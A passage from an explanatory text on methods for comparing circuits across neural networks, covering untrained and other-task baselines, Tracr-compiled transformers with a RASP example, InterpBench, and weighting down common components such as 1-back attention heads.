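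**Untrained networks and other tasks.** Comparing a network with an untrained one of the same design shows how much similarity comes from the architecture or, as with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, from the comparison method itself. Comparing it with a network trained on another task also captures similarity that comes from training in general. This second baseline will often be higher, and a convincing score has to exceed both. Language models all learn to predict text, so it is hard to find one trained on a truly different task, but researchers can instead compare circuits for unrelated tasks.

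Pairs of networks that produce the same outputs with different algorithms are the hardest non-matches, and a test without them can be too easy. If all the non-matches involved untrained networks, a method could pass by detecting whether a network had been trained. Marchezan and colleagues describe a similar problem in clone detection, where a detector trained on very dissimilar non-clones may rely on trivial clues.

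Someone should label each known pair directly, which was not done for BigCloneBench. Researchers should also choose the threshold on some tasks and test it on others. Splitting the pairs at random instead may repeat the mistake that Kitsios and colleagues found in work on learned detectors.

### Compiled transformers

It is hard to find pairs of networks with known algorithms, but researchers can build them. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in a small language called RASP. In simplified notation, this one calculates what share of the text tokens so far are the letter x:

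```python
is_x = (tokens == "x")                       # MLP block
so_far = select(indices, indices, "<=")      # attention pattern
share = aggregate(so_far, is_x)              # attention head
```

The `select` line makes each position attend to itself and all earlier positions. The `aggregate` line averages the values of `is_x` at those positions. For the input x x y x, the results are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so a researcher knows exactly where the network stores it.

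A second program could calculate the share of text tokens that are not x and subtract it from 1. The two compiled networks would have the same outputs but different intermediate values. Whether they count as different algorithms depends on the level of detail, as with the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. The researcher would still know how they differ, and could choose programs that differ more.

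Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Training often spreads a feature over several parts, makes one part serve several tasks, or creates backups like those in GPT-2 small. A compiler normally does none of this unless someone programs it to. *Tracr* acknowledges that its networks are limited in expressiveness, efficiency and realism, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. A method that fails on compiled networks is therefore unlikely to work on trained ones, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on trained ones.

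Artificial cases can also favour a judge that shares their origin. Marchezan and colleagues compared their detector with three general language models on two collections. Only DeepSeek-R1 beat the detector, and only on a collection whose clones DeepSeek-R1 had helped generate. A method tuned on the output of one compiler could similarly learn patterns specific to that compiler.

In general, labels are less certain for more natural networks. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers from 2024, is a compromise between the two. Its developers used ordinary training methods but rewarded each network for following a known algorithm internally, much as Sun and Toneva did for their hand-coded algorithms. The weights look more like those of a normal network, though this kind of training may still produce an unusually clean mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues' networks with two rules are more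 realistic because their training didn't specify an internal structure, but the researchers then had to establish by experiment that the two mechanisms were separate.

### Parts that nearly every model has

*Boilerplate* is code that appears in many programs because the language or a library requires it, or because programmers habitually write it. Java classes, for example, often contain short methods that only return or set one value. Two programs can share such methods and have nothing else in common. To reduce misleading matches, detectors ignore very short matches or code that occurs almost everywhere. Schuler and colleagues, for example, ignored the calls that a standard interface required.

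Language models seem to have a counterpart, though only by analogy. Trott's 1-back heads, which attend mainly to the previous token, appeared in Pythia models of every size tested. If two models share only parts like these, we learn little about how they solve a particular task.

One remedy, borrowed from text search, is to give rare parts more weight. If *n* of *N* reference networks contain a part, its weight is

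log(*N*/*n*).

With 100 reference networks, a part found in 98 of them has a weight of 0.02, and a part found in two has a weight of 3.9. Suppose two circuits share six of the common parts, and each has two rare parts that the other lacks. Their unweighted overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. With the weights, it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 15.6), which is less than 0.01.

To apply this, a researcher must first decide which parts of different networks correspond, and mistakes here will distort the weights. The weights also depend on the choice of reference networks, because a part that is common among models from one developer may be rare elsewhere.

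Down-weighting common parts makes sense when testing whether two models are more alike than two arbitrary models would be, but it can mislead someone who wants to apply an explanation of one model to the other. For example, a copying mechanism may depend on a 1-back head even though such heads are common. If the second model lacks that head or uses it differently, the explanation fails for that model even if all the rare parts match.
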